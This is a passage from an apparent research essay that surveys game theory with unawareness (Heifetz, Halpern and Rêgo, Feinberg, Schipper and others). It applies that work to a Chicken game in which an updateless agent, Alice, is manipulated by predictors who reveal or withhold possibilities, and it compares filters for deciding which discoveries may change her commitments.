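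She might also come up with a false explanation. In a third variant, it occurs to her that the expert might gain from the second policy at her expense. That would explain his recommendation, so she again ignores his advice.

Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, sets out a more general proof, based on work by Dekel and colleagues, that a single list of possible states can't represent unawareness. The proof makes three assumptions about an agent that is unaware of some event A:

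1. It doesn't know A, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know A.
2. It never knows that it is unaware of A in particular.
3. It is unaware that it is unaware of A.

Suppose the agent is unaware of A, and let U be the statement that it is. The third assumption implies that the agent is also unaware of U, and the first then implies that it doesn't know that it doesn't know U. But the second implies that the agent never knows U, so "the agent doesn't know U" is true in every state on the list. An agent that knows whatever is true in every state must know this as well. This is a contradiction, so such an agent can't be unaware of anything.

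Zhao credits the solution to Li and to Heifetz and colleagues, who give the agent its own smaller list of states, which leaves out a whole question. For example, a worker considering a job might think only about whether the pay is high or low, so her list has two states. The full list has four, because working conditions can also be good or bad.

### A game made of several trees

Heifetz and colleagues apply the same idea to games. They start with a tree of every move the players can physically make, then remove actions to get smaller trees whose remaining paths lead to the same outcomes and payoffs as before. Each point where somebody moves or the game ends is a node, and one tree is richer than another if it contains all of the other's nodes.

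The concert game has two trees. The richer one starts with Ann's choice of whether to tell Ben about Mozart. The poorer one contains only the choice between Bach and Stravinsky. Ann has no earlier move in it, because Ben can't imagine her telling him about a concert he has never heard of.

The model then has to specify what each player has in mind at each node. In an ordinary game, a player's information set consists of the nodes he can't tell apart, including the one he is actually at. Heifetz and colleagues allow a player's information set to lie in a poorer tree instead. If Ann keeps quiet, the game is at a node in the richer tree, but Ben's information set is in the poorer one. If she tells him about Mozart, his information set is in the richer tree too. A revelation is a move that shifts another player's information set to a richer tree, as a dare does to Alice's in Chicken.

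A few rules keep the trees consistent. Players can't imagine having actions that they don't have. As in Chicken, they never become less aware, and they expect to keep seeing the game as they see it now. Ann sees both trees, so she can reason about what Ben would do in the poorer one, but Ben can't reason about the richer one until she tells him about Mozart.

Game theorists usually handle differences in information by adding a chance move at the start of the game. Here, chance would pick one of the trees, and Ben would be certain it had picked the poorer one. When Ann told him about Mozart, he would have to become certain it had picked the richer one. He can't move from one certainty to the other by Bayes' rule, so Heifetz and colleagues have to specify his beliefs separately for each information set.

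A strategy also has a different meaning in these games, because it can include responses the player couldn't have planned in advance. Ben's strategy might be to go to Mozart if Ann tells him about it and to Bach otherwise, but he couldn't have formed the first part before she told him. Heifetz and colleagues interpret a strategy as the modeller's list of what a player would do under each view of the game he might come to have. Similarly, only the modeller or a predictor that foresees Alice's response to crazy predictors could specify that response at time 0.

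For the same reason, a player can't choose at random in advance among strategies that include actions she hasn't thought of. Foo and Schipper prove that if she has perfect recall and doesn't make up false memories, every such advance choice has an equivalent in which she randomizes separately at each information set when she reaches it.

### Two other ways to write the game down

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives an example in which Ann can either end the game, so that she and Ben get 1 each, or let Ben move. One of his two moves would get her 0. The other would get her more than 1, but she is unaware of it. In one Nash equilibrium of the full game, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, she lets him move and he makes the move that is better for her. However, she ends the game because she is unaware of that move.

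Halpern and Rêgo label each node of an ordinary game tree with the sequences of moves that the player moving there is aware of, and call the result an augmented game. Since the players may disagree about which game they are in, a full description includes one augmented game for the modeller and one for each game that a player might think is real. Each player has a separate strategy for each game that he or she might think is real. The strategies form a generalized Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to what the others do in the same game, and Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

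In some models, a player's information set can include histories that the player has never thought of. If Ben is unaware that Ann can defect in a prisoner's dilemma, his information set may still include the history in which she defected. Heifetz and colleagues leave such histories out, so their information sets show only what a player has in mind. Foo and Schipper use that version for this reason, though they say that all these approaches share the same underlying notion of awareness.

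Halpern and Rêgo can also represent a player who suspects she is missing something. They add a "virtual" move to her game tree for something the other player might do that she can't describe, and give it the payoffs she expects to follow. They compare this with a chess program that looks some moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. A virtual move is like a catch-all hypothesis with payoffs, so it can affect what she does. In their example, one side in a war suspects that the enemy has some unknown technology and becomes more willing to make peace. The enemy could presumably encourage this suspicion with hints, without naming a weapon.

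Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, models the players' views of the game and of one another as a collection of ordinary games: the one Ann sees, the one she thinks Ben sees, the one she thinks Ben thinks she sees, and so on. If Ann thinks Ben is considering some action, that action must also be in the game she sees.

Feinberg's first example shows that players can lose even if both are aware of every action. Ann and Ben have three actions each. Ann wrongly believes that Ben doesn't know about her third action, and he knows that she believes this. If each also knew what the other was aware of, they would play the only equilibrium and get 2 each. But Ann thinks Ben sees a game without her third action. In that game, the equilibrium that is best for both gives them 3 each. Ann expects Ben to play his part in it, and she plans to use her third action to get 4. Ben foresees this and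 makes his best reply, which leaves Ann with 0 and him with 1.

One can translate Feinberg's simultaneous-move games into ordinary games of incomplete information, where players are uncertain about one another but aware of every possibility. The translation doesn't preserve his equilibrium, though, because the usual equilibrium of the translated game also allows behavior that Feinberg's equilibrium excludes.

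### Being rational without foreseeing one's own discoveries

Halpern and Rêgo, and separately Feinberg, extend Nash equilibrium to players who are unaware of some part of the game. Heifetz and colleagues doubt that this makes sense while players are still making discoveries. People reach an equilibrium by learning how others behave or by agreeing on it beforehand, and neither prepares a player to discover that the game is different from what he thought.

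Heifetz and colleagues instead use extensive-form rationalizability, which eliminates strategies in rounds. The first round eliminates strategies that no reasonable system of beliefs would make a best choice. In later rounds, players must explain what they have seen by the others' remaining strategies if any of these fit, and may conclude that somebody is irrational only if none do.

In the concert game, this first eliminates Ben's strategies of going anywhere but Mozart once he knows about it, and Ann's strategy of keeping quiet and going to Mozart alone. Next it eliminates her strategy of keeping quiet and going to Stravinsky, because her payoff would be at most 1. If she had refused Ben the car, he could now conclude that she was going to Bach. But when he is unaware of Mozart, he doesn't see that she has given up anything, so Bach and Stravinsky both remain reasonable choices for him.

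Rationalizability requires players to choose well at each point, given the game as they see it then, but not to prepare for discoveries or keep earlier commitments. By this standard, Alice would swerve at every dare in Chicken, like any agent that updates in the ordinary way. These models therefore describe how awareness spreads among players who don't bind themselves, but don't determine how an updateless agent should revise its policy.

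### Asking why somebody brought it up

When one player tells another about a new possibility, the listener can ask why she mentioned it. Heifetz and colleagues think he should, because it is implausible that she made him aware of something relevant by accident. For instance, when Ann tells Ben about the Mozart concert, he can infer that she plans to go to it, because any other plan would give her a payoff of 0.

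In Ozbay's (2007) model of strategic announcements, as Heifetz and colleagues describe it, an announcer can make a decision maker aware of further states of the world before she acts. In Ozbay's equilibrium, she uses forward induction to interpret the announcement. She has to consider why the announcer would find it worthwhile to mention the new states, and can't take the announcement at face value.

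This limits manipulation only if the announcer has less reason to make the claim when it is false. The following application to Chicken is not Ozbay's. Suppose predictors have payoffs that mirror Alice's, and can warn her before the game that some of them have bound themselves to dare. If she yields to any predictor that warns her, giving the warning raises a bound predictor's payoff from −10 to 0 and a normal predictor's from −1 to 0. If warning her carries no penalty, both types do it, so asking why a predictor warned her does not help Alice tell whether it is bound.

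Now suppose giving a warning lowers the predictor's payoff by 2. A normal predictor would lose 2 to gain 1, so it keeps quiet and swerves. A bound predictor gives the warning, because it then gets −2 instead of −10. Alice can therefore yield to predictors that give a warning and dare against all others. If 20 per cent of predictors are bound, this policy gets her −0.2 on average, better than always yielding (−1), always daring (−2) or randomizing (−0.38). Normal predictors also have no reason to bind themselves, because they would get −2 instead of the −1 they get by swerving.

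Alice doesn't have to update on the warning to do this, because yielding only to predictors that have paid is a policy she can evaluate from time 0. But the cost has to be more than 1 and less than 10, and she must be able to check that the predictor paid it. She would still crash into any predictor that enjoys crashing, since it wouldn't pay to avoid a crash.

Forward induction doesn't protect a player when the other player stays silent about a possibility he is unaware of. If Ben doesn't know that there is a Mozart concert, he can't wonder why Ann didn't mention it.

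### Games that destroy themselves

Once a player discovers a new possibility, she plays a different game the next time. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) gives an example in which a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two actions the agent might take, and would rather delegate in either case. But the agent has a third action that she doesn't know about, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her a payoff of 0. She delegates, and he takes it. The next time, she knows about the third action and does the job herself.

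The existing solution concepts for games with unawareness all predict what happens the first time the game is played. Schipper objects to calling this outcome an equilibrium, because an equilibrium should be able to last. Here, the principal delegates only because of how she sees the game, and by delegating she learns that her view was wrong. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying".

Schipper follows the players from one game to the next. After each game, their information sets move to trees that include what they have discovered, while their other information stays the same. Since players never lose awareness and there are finitely many trees, the discoveries must eventually stop. Schipper calls the resulting game self-confirming. He proves that, from any finite starting game, rational play can lead to a self-confirming game with an equilibrium in which nobody's awareness changes during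 play, everybody chooses well given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs.

Players can still be unaware of important possibilities when discoveries stop. In an extended version of the example, the principal has another move, unknown to the agent, that would lead to the best outcome for both. She can make it only if he first makes a choice that looks bad to him. He takes his third option instead, so she does the job herself from then on and he never learns about her other move. She would like to tell him about it but has no way to do so in the game. If he had made the bad-looking choice by mistake, she would have responded with that move, and they could have gone on playing that way.

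A player who suspects he is missing something may look for it. In another of Schipper's examples, a player can end the game with a payoff of 4 or make a move that seems to guarantee 3 but can also lead to something he is unaware of. If he suspects nothing, he takes the 4 and never finds out. If he suspects something is there and expects it to be good enough, he makes the second move. Players with such suspicions can therefore remain in a steady state only if they have decided not to investigate further.

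### A surprise works only once

A counterpart can surprise an agent with a given possibility only once. Feinberg gives an example in which players take this into account. Ann and Ben play a prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Both know that they can defect, but each thinks the other is unaware of this option and would become aware of it as soon as either player defected.

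If all this were common knowledge, the standard argument is that they would defect in every round and get 0. As it is, Ann expects that if she waits until the last round to defect, she will get 2 in each of the first nine rounds and 3 in the tenth, for a total of 21. If she defected in round nine, Ben would defect in round ten, and she would get 16 from the first eight rounds, 3 from the ninth and 0 from the tenth, for a total of 19. Ben reasons the same way, so they cooperate for nine rounds and both defect in the tenth, and each gets 18.

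Ann and Ben wait until the last round to use a surprise because there are no later rounds in which it could hurt them. Someone who has dealt peacefully with a counterpart for a long time therefore can't be sure that it has no surprise in reserve.

A player may also reveal an option so that declining it later signals what she will do instead. In an example Schipper credits to Byung Soo Lee, Ann and Ben play the battle of the sexes twice, without the Mozart concert. Ann can take an outside option worth 2 to her instead of going to a concert, but Ben is unaware of this option until she takes it the first time. The second time, she turns it down. Ben reasons that she would pass up 2 only to go to the Bach concert, so he goes there too.

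Discovery protects the principal in Schipper's first example because she can stop delegating, but it doesn't protect Alice if she responds by yielding from then on.

Schipper's argument that discoveries come to an end also relies on three assumptions that manipulation may violate. Schipper assumes that the same players meet each time, but a counterpart that keeps meeting new agents can use the same surprise on each of them. The players are also assumed to care only about the current game, so they have no reason to save a surprise for a later one. Finally, Schipper assumes that everything the players discover is a real part of a finite game, but a counterpart that invents hypotheses can always make up another.

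## What can a counterpart achieve by withholding possibilities?

A counterpart that never invents anything can still choose which real possibilities to mention. Suppose the road has a third type of predictor, the bluffer, which dares whatever Alice's policy is but turns aside at the last moment if she dares too. She then gets 0, as she does when a normal predictor swerves. If she yields, she gets −1. The bluffer is an addition to Macé and colleagues' game and doesn't come from the literature. For now, Alice must either always dare or yield to every predictor that dares.

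If she knew about all three types of predictor, her prior would give the normal, crazy and bluffing types weights of 17, 3 and 20. When she knows about only some types, she keeps their weights in the same proportions.

| Types Alice has conceived of | p | Always dare, as she sees it | Yield, as she sees it | Her policy | What that policy is worth by her fully aware prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
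| Normal | 0 | 0 | −1 | Always dare | −0.75 |
| Normal and crazy | 0.15 | −1.5 | −1 | Yield | −1 |
| All three | 0.075 | −0.75 | −1 | Always dare | −0.75 |

Alice dares if nobody tells her anything. Suppose a normal predictor truthfully tells her that some predictors dare whatever she does. Her p rises to 3/20, she yields, and the predictor gets the outcome it likes best. If it had also mentioned bluffers, p would have been only 3/40 and she would have kept daring. Under her fully aware prior, her expected payoff per encounter is 0.25 lower when she hears only about the predictors that always dare than when she hears about both types or neither.

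When p was 0.2 and nobody was hiding anything, the predictor exploited Alice but also saved her from crashes that would have hurt her more than the exploitation did. This time she loses more by conceding than she gains by avoiding crashes. Clifton claims that counterparts gain only by revealing what the agent would have wanted to know. That claim needs a qualification, because Alice would have wanted to hear about crazy predictors only if she also heard about bluffers.

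EA-OMU doesn't protect her, because her open-minded prior covers only what she has conceived of so far. She will go back to daring if somebody later mentions bluffers, but she is unlikely to discover them on her own. Once she yields, every predictor dares and never has to turn aside, so a bluffer looks just like the others.

Randomizing helps here too. Whether Alice knows about two types or all three, her best policy is to yield with probability just under 0.9. This is worth about −0.59 by her fully aware prior, so the half-truth leaves her better off than always daring did. A counterpart can mislead an Alice who can randomize only if bluffers are much more common. With weights of 4, 6 and 90, if she hears only about crazy predictors, she sees p = 0.6, so she always yields and gets −1. If she knew about the bluffers, she would always dare, which is worth −0.6.

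### Why silence usually gives a seller away

Withholding information works badly against someone who knows what kind of information is missing. Suppose sellers can withhold evidence about their products but can't falsify it. Those with the best products show their evidence. Buyers infer that a seller who shows nothing has something worse, so sellers with the second-best products gain by showing theirs. The same reasoning applies to the third-best, and so on, until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain by showing evidence. Buyers can work this out, so they learn as much from a seller's silence as they would from the evidence. Economists call this result unraveling.

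Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, derive it by requiring players to be cautious. They eliminate strategies in rounds, as in the concert game, but each player must give some probability to every surviving strategy of the other players. A cautious buyer who hears a vague claim can't dismiss the worst product that fits it, so a seller with anything better has a reason to be precise. Heifetz and colleagues show that this leads to unraveling if everyone is fully aware, but may fail to if buyers are unaware of something.

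They think caution suits players who may be unaware, and point out that "aware" goes back to a Germanic word for wary. One of their reviewers argued that such players should realise that their opponents may have good reasons for strategies that look pointless. But their definition makes a player cautious only about strategies she can conceive of. If a buyer has never thought of some attribute of a product, she can't guard against the worst case for it, and she won't notice if the seller doesn't mention it.

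### An experiment with a hidden feature

Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested this with a game in which a seller knows whether a product's quality is 2 or 3 and whether it has feature a or feature b. The buyer can buy one to four units at $4 each, and the seller's payoff is the amount the buyer pays. The table shows the buyer's payoff in dollars after paying.

| Units bought | Quality 2, feature a | Quality 2, feature b | Quality 3, feature b | Quality 3, feature a |
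| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

From left to right, the buyer does best to buy one, two, three and four units. The seller can be vague but can't rule out the truth. Suppose the product has quality 2 and feature a, and the seller says only that the quality is 2. A buyer who knows about the features can reason that a seller whose product had feature b would have said so to sell a second unit. She concludes that the product has feature a and buys one unit, which gets her $14 and the seller $4.

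A buyer who has never heard of the features sees the payoffs for feature b, so she buys two units. She and the seller each get $8. By keeping quiet, the seller gains $4 and costs her $6. If the quality had been 3, the seller would have wanted to mention feature a, because the buyer would then buy four units instead of three. Sellers therefore have an incentive to reveal this feature when it raises sales and hide it when it lowers them.

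Li and Schipper ran 18 sessions with 378 participants at the University of California, Davis. For 15 rounds, participants played a simpler game in which products differed only in quality, changing partners and often roles. In the last round, the seller learned about the features. In half the sessions the buyer did too, and in the other half she learned about them only if the seller's message mentioned them. They looked at the last-round games in which the product had quality 2 and feature a, and counted information as having unraveled if the buyer knew about the features and bought one unit.

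Information unravelled in 15 of 35 games (43 per cent) when buyers knew about the features from the start, and in 5 of 23 (22 per cent) when they didn't. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few games it is weak evidence. If buyers' awareness made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would arise about 8 per cent of the time. The theory also predicts that information always unravels when buyers are fully aware, but it didn't in more than half of those games.

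A later version of the paper weakens the case further. Li and Schipper (2025) again find results consistent with the prediction, but attribute them to buyers' confusion when sellers naively mention the second attribute, whereas in the theory unraveling fails because sellers keep quiet. Screenshots in Li and Schipper's (2025) *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"* suggest one possible source of the confusion. In the Chinese sessions, buyers who knew about the features from the start saw the new payoff table on a separate screen before the seller's message arrived, while buyers who learned about them from the seller saw the table, the message and the purchase decision together.

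Another experiment helps explain why unraveling is incomplete even among people who know what is missing. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) found more disclosure when participants decided one after another and when disclosing cost little, and almost full disclosure under both conditions together. Both changes reduce the number of steps participants have to reason through, so they can help someone who has failed to draw a conclusion from silence, though not someone who hasn't noticed it.

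### What contractors reveal and what they hide

In the bluffer example, predictors want Alice to know about types that make daring look dangerous but not about types that make it look safe. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, find the same pattern in procurement. A principal, such as a government buying a weapon system, offers a menu of contracts to an agent whose cost per unit she doesn't know. She has never thought of some possible costs, and he can tell her about any of them before she draws up the menu.

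Suppose, for example, that the principal has thought of two possible unit costs, just under $2 and just under $3. To buy 10 units from a high-cost contractor, she has to pay $30. A low-cost contractor could take the same contract and make about $10, so any contract she designs for him has to leave him at least that much. Economists call this profit an information rent.

Now suppose she hears that some contractors have costs just under $4, and adds a contract for 6 units at $24. A contractor with a cost just under $3 could take this contract and make about $6, so she has to raise the price of the 10 units to $36 to keep him from switching. A contractor with a cost just under $2 could then make about $16 from the 10 units. Both contractors gain $6 because the principal learned about a contractor with higher costs than theirs.

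Francetich and Schipper show that every high-cost type of contractor the principal has overlooked wants to tell her about such costs, because otherwise she won't offer him a contract he can accept. When there are three types in all, the two she already knows about want to tell her as well. With more types, telling her can hurt a lower-cost type, because she considers who would have had a reason to tell her and may conclude that she is probably facing a high-cost contractor. She may then offer no contract designed for the lower-cost type, who has to settle for one meant for another type.

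If the principal has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her about them, so she stays unaware. The news would make every contractor look worse to her, and those with low costs can earn more under the menu she would offer without it. In Chicken, crazy predictors correspond to the high-cost types and bluffers to the low-cost ones.

### Insurers, advertisers and employers

An insurer may know about risks that its customer hasn't thought of. In a 2012 model by Filiz-Ozbay, as Francetich and Schipper describe it, the insurer has an incentive to mention some of these risks in the contract and leave others out. Zhao suggests that a homeowner may think a "calamity" less likely than "fire, explosion, earthquake, lightning, theft, storm or flood", because the general word doesn't bring all of these to mind. An insurer would then have reason to list the risks when selling cover against them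 and to use the general word when excluding them.

Francetich and Schipper mention several other models in which the better-informed side tells only part of what it knows. In one by Auster and Pavoni, a principal lets an agent choose among actions, and the agent tells the principal only about the extreme ones. In one by Lei and Zhao, the agent reveals only some of the circumstances the principal has overlooked, and principals who have overlooked more leave more projects to the agent. In a model by von Thadden and Zhao, an employer can also gain by leaving a worker unaware of something he could do. Telling him might improve his work, but the employer would then have to pay him more to keep him from choosing another action he has just learned about.

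An auctioneer may have to publish everything she knows about a characteristic of the item once she mentions it. In that case, according to *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024), she keeps bidders unaware of the characteristic whenever disclosing it would lower the highest valuation she can expect among them.

Often, some of a firm's consumers know that a product might have side effects and grow suspicious if the firm doesn't discuss them, while others have never thought about side effects. An announcement to everyone reassures the first group but may alarm the second. Li, Peitz and Zhao find that such a firm discloses more when it can target its messages more precisely, because it can then inform one group without alerting the other. An increase in disclosure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that unaware consumers are learning anything. Li and colleagues suggest that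 a regulator might make disclosure mandatory. This could help, but a rule can name only the possibilities the regulator has thought of.

### Suspecting that something is missing

Alice doesn't have to assume that she has thought of everything. In the formal model in Grant and Quiggin's *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), she can't come to believe that she is unaware of something, because she believes whatever is true in every course of events she considers possible, and none of these contains anything she is unaware of. But she can reach this belief by induction. She has often discovered things she hadn't thought of, so she will probably do so again. She also sees that other people overlook things, and has no reason to think that she is an exception.

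Grant and Quiggin suggest that such a person adopt a rule of thumb against actions that she expects, by induction, to have unforeseen consequences. They apply this to speculative trades, where a trader who suspects she is missing something can decline the deal, and discuss it as a possible basis for the precautionary principle in environmental regulation. The rule works best when one option leaves things as they are. In Chicken, both daring and yielding might have consequences that Alice hasn't foreseen, so she can't use the rule to choose between them.

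She could instead give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, as Macé and colleagues recommend in the comments on their post. Whether this helps depends on how she expects daring to turn out against predictors she hasn't thought of. Suppose she has heard about crazy predictors but not bluffers, so daring seems worth −1.5. If she assumes that the unknown types are like the ones she knows, daring is still worth −1.5 and she yields. If she assumes that they would all crash into her, she has even more reason to yield. She dares only if she assumes that they would get out of her way and gives the catch-all more than a third of her prior.

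Expecting the worst about whatever a speaker hasn't mentioned protects a buyer but can harm Alice. Sellers hide defects, whereas predictors hide reasons to dare, so Alice should suspect that what a predictor hasn't mentioned would be good news for a driver who dares. In both cases, the listener can consider what the speaker wants her to do and suspect that it has left out reasons against doing it, even if she doesn't know what those reasons are.

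To act on this suspicion, she needs some idea of how likely the omission is and how much it matters. Suppose she thinks that with probability h, the predictor has left out something that would halve p. Always daring is then worth −0.75h − 1.5(1 − h), which is better than −1 if h is above 2/3. She could estimate h roughly from experience, for instance if most past warnings turned out to be incomplete in the predictor's favor. But if she distrusts a warning that is complete, she dares when p is 0.15 and loses an average of 0.5 more than she would by yielding.

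Suspicion might also lead an agent to spend time looking for what she has missed. In Zhao's (2009) *Strategic Mis-Selling and Pre-Contractual Cognition*, a seller knows whether a standard product is right for a buyer, and the buyer can try to work this out before signing. In a single dealing, there is no equilibrium in which the seller always reports truthfully which product is appropriate, even though the buyer might discover the truth. If the mismatch would be small and the seller would owe the buyer little compensation, the seller always claims that the standard product is right.

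### Informants with opposed interests

Alice could also ask someone who wants her to dare, such as a rival of the predictor who would like to see it back down. Another predictor wouldn't help, because all three types want her to yield and so have no reason to mention bluffers.

This informant would mention bluffers but has no reason to mention crazy predictors. If Alice hears from both sides, she learns about all three types and dares. If she hears only from the rival, she also dares, which happens to be right at these weights. But if crazy predictors were common enough for yielding to be right, the rival's partial account would mislead her, just as the predictor's did. She therefore benefits from hearing opposed informants, provided that between them they know about every type that matters.

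Election campaigns include such informants. Schipper and Woo (2019) model candidates sending messages to voters who may be unaware of some political issues. A message can raise an issue and also reveal something about the candidate's plans. Heifetz and colleagues report that whether information unravels depends on political competition, targeted messages, negative campaigning and voters' reasoning about candidates' motives.

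Negative campaigning could matter because a candidate with an unpopular position on an issue would rather not bring it up, but his opponent can. Targeted messages make this harder if the candidate can raise the issue only with voters who will like his position and his opponent can't reach the rest. Competition also fails to expose the issue if both candidates hold the unpopular position, since neither gains by reminding voters of it. Likewise, two firms whose products have the same defect may both keep quiet about it.

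Opposed informants can also invent possibilities. A rival who wants Alice to dare could describe bluffers who don't exist. Having more informants helps her discover omitted possibilities, but she still has to decide how much prior probability to give each new hypothesis.

### Rewarding full revelation

An informant that would lose by revealing a possibility might still reveal it if someone compensated it for the loss. Suppose players can transfer payoffs in Chicken, and Alice knows about crazy predictors but not bluffers. A normal predictor that tells her about bluffers before their game loses 1, because it has to swerve when it could have dared and won. By her fully aware prior, Alice gains 0.25 per encounter from the information, so paying the predictor just over 1 is worthwhile for her if she expects clearly more than four encounters.

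If she asked after the game, even a small reward might persuade the predictor to tell her about bluffers, because a predictor that won't meet her again no longer has any reason to keep quiet about them. It might still refuse if it expected to meet other drivers who would hear about bluffers from her.

Alice can't offer a reward for mentioning bluffers specifically, because she has never thought of them. She has to offer one for any possibility that would change her policy, which encourages informants to make possibilities up. Economists have looked for ways to reward people for revealing possibilities without requiring anyone to describe those possibilities in advance.

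In Piermont (2024), a decision maker and an expert interact in rounds. She proposes a contract, and he can then make her aware of something new. She takes it into account in a new proposal, and he decides again whether to reveal more. Francetich and Schipper describe the aim as giving the expert an incentive to reveal novel aspects of the decision. In Chicken, a predictor that has made the agent aware of crazy predictors would reveal bluffers in the next round only if it expected to do at least as well as by stopping there.

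Pram and Schipper (2025) consider several participants who may each be aware of different things. They start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which set payments so that participants do best by reporting their valuations honestly. Francetich and Schipper explain that the standard versions can fail to reach the best outcome given everything the participants are collectively aware of. Pram and Schipper therefore add a mediator, who tells everyone about all the possibilities contained in the participants' reports. Participants can then revise their reports, and the process repeats until nobody wants to revise further. The mechanism then chooses an outcome and sets the payments.

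The procurement mechanism adapts the reverse second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid. In an invented example of why revision matters, two contractors bid to repair a house. The first knows that the ground needs draining and that the job, including drainage, will cost him $110,000. The second hasn't thought of drainage and expects a cost of $90,000, but with drainage the job will cost him $130,000. If both bid what they expect the job to cost, the second wins, receives $110,000 and loses $20,000. If the first contractor's report mentions drainage and the second can revise his bid to $130,000, the first, who can do the job for less, wins and gains $20,000 by revealing what he knows.

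According to Francetich and Schipper, this auction pools the contractors' awareness, leads to an efficient outcome, balances the budget and leaves everyone willing to take part. An efficient outcome is best for the participants as a group, but it doesn't guarantee the least aware participant a good share. The auction also needs a mediator whose rules everyone accepts before it starts. Alice has no mediator in Chicken, and a predictor that benefits from her ignorance would want compensation for accepting one.

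Any reward for revealing information works better if somebody can check the information. Herweg and Schmidt (2020) propose a procurement procedure for cases where a seller may know of flaws in the buyer's design. A neutral arbitrator oversees it, and the parties don't have to describe possible flaws in advance. Francetich and Schipper point out that the proposal depends on being able to verify reported flaws, and that in practice buyers and contractors often disagree about this afterwards.

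Alice could check a claim about bluffers by daring for a while. If the claim is true and the weights are right, 20 of every 23 predictors that still dare against her will turn aside. If an informant invented the bluffers to earn the reward, the first predictor that dares against her will crash into her, and she will lose 10.

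## Which awareness events should be allowed to change a commitment?

Alice could revise her policy after every awareness event, ignore them all, or adopt a filter, which is a rule she fixes in advance for which events may change her policy. EA-OMU has no filter, closed-mindedness blocks every event, and UE-OMU blocks events after which revising would make her exploitable. Alice would like a filter that lets through news of real dangers but blocks moves by counterparts who only want her to yield.

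In Chicken, she can't build such a filter from the event alone, because a dare brings her to h3 whether the predictor is crazy or normal. At p = 0.2, the best filter based only on the event passes dares at random, just under nine times in ten, which is worth −0.38 if the predictor can't foresee the draw. To do better, she needs other evidence of the predictor's type.

### How accurate does a filter have to be?

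Suppose crazy predictors lock their steering before the game, and Alice has a camera that can check for a lock through the other car's windscreen. The camera sometimes misses a lock or reports one that isn't there. When a predictor dares, Alice yields if the camera reports a lock and dares if it doesn't. Predictors know how often the camera errs but can't foresee what it will report about them. The following calculation, which doesn't come from the literature, again assumes that the predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's and that p is 0.2.

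Let g be the share of genuine events (dares by crazy predictors) that pass the filter, and n the share of adversarial events (dares by normal predictors) that pass. Alice loses 1 when a dare passes and 10 when it doesn't, so a crazy predictor costs her 10 − 9g on average. As with random yielding, a normal predictor dares only if n is above 0.9. The filter is therefore worth

- −p(10 − 9g) if n is below 0.9, and
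- −p(10 − 9g) − (1 − p)(10 − 9n) if n is above 0.9.

| Filter | Genuine events passed | Adversarial events passed | Normal predictors | Value to Alice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | Dare | −1 |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 0% | Swerve | −2 |
| Random | Just under 90% | Just under 90% | Swerve | −0.38 |
| Strict camera | 80% | 10% | Swerve | −0.56 |
| Middling camera | 99% | 50% | Swerve | −0.22 |
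| Lax camera | 100% | 95% | Dare | −1.36 |

A filter that blocks too few adversarial events to deter adversaries only adds crashes. Alice would be better off without the lax camera, even though it never misses a lock and catches one normal predictor in twenty. A normal predictor expects −0.5 from daring against Alice when she uses the camera, so it dares. As a result, 4% of all encounters end in a crash with a normal predictor, which Alice would have avoided by always yielding.

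However, she doesn't have to block many adversarial events. The middling camera would pass half of normal predictors' dares, but she loses nothing by this, because a normal predictor won't dare when it has an even chance of crashing. The strict camera blocks nine adversarial events in ten but does worse than random yielding, because it also blocks a fifth of the genuine events, and each genuine event it blocks ends in a crash. To beat random yielding, a camera has to pass more than 90 per cent of genuine events and fewer than 90 per cent of adversarial ones.

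Alice can also randomize her response to a camera. If she yields only 94 per cent of the time when the lax camera reports a lock, a normal predictor's dare would succeed slightly less than nine times in ten, so the predictor swerves. Her policy is then worth about −0.31 instead of −1.36. With the strict camera, she can yield 88 per cent of the time when it reports no lock, which raises the value from −0.56 to −0.24.

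At p = 0.2, even a perfect camera would get her only −0.2, because she still has to yield to every crazy predictor. That is 0.18 better than yielding at random. The advantage peaks at about 0.47, when p is 10/19 and yielding at random and always yielding both get her −1. A good camera matters more if predictors can foresee her random draws. At p = 0.2, she would then get −1 without a camera, so a perfect one would improve her result by 0.8.

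### Signs that the predictor can see or fake

These figures depend on the predictor not knowing what the camera will report. Suppose Alice instead looks for dented bumpers, which 99 per cent of crazy predictors and half of normal ones have. The rates are the same as for the middling camera, but each predictor knows whether its own bumper is dented. Normal predictors with dents dare and normal predictors without dents swerve, so Alice's policy is worth −0.62 instead of −0.22.

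A normal predictor can also dent its own bumper with a hammer. If the dent lowers its payoff by less than 1, it does better by denting the bumper and daring than by swerving. Once all normal predictors do this, Alice gets about −1.02, slightly less than she would without a filter, because she yields to every normal predictor and still crashes into the rare crazy one whose bumper is intact. If she measured the share of normal predictors with dents before anyone knew she cared about dents, she can't use that figure to predict the share afterwards.

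### Filters that don't mention crazy predictors

Alice could think of looking for locks or dents only if she already knew about crazy predictors, so if she fixes a filter at time 0, she has to state it in terms that could apply to any new possibility. The table compares four such filters.

| The filter passes an event if | What it lets through | What it wrongly blocks | How a counterpart gets round it |
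| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interested party caused it | Alice's own discoveries and remarks by bystanders | True warnings from the other side | It plants the idea with a bystander |
| She would have thought of it unaided | Possibilities within reach of ordinary reflection | Facts that only the counterpart knows | It raises a possibility she would have reached later, at a moment that suits it |
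| A disinterested party confirms it | Possibilities that somebody has checked | True ones that nobody can check in time | It tells a half-truth that survives checking |
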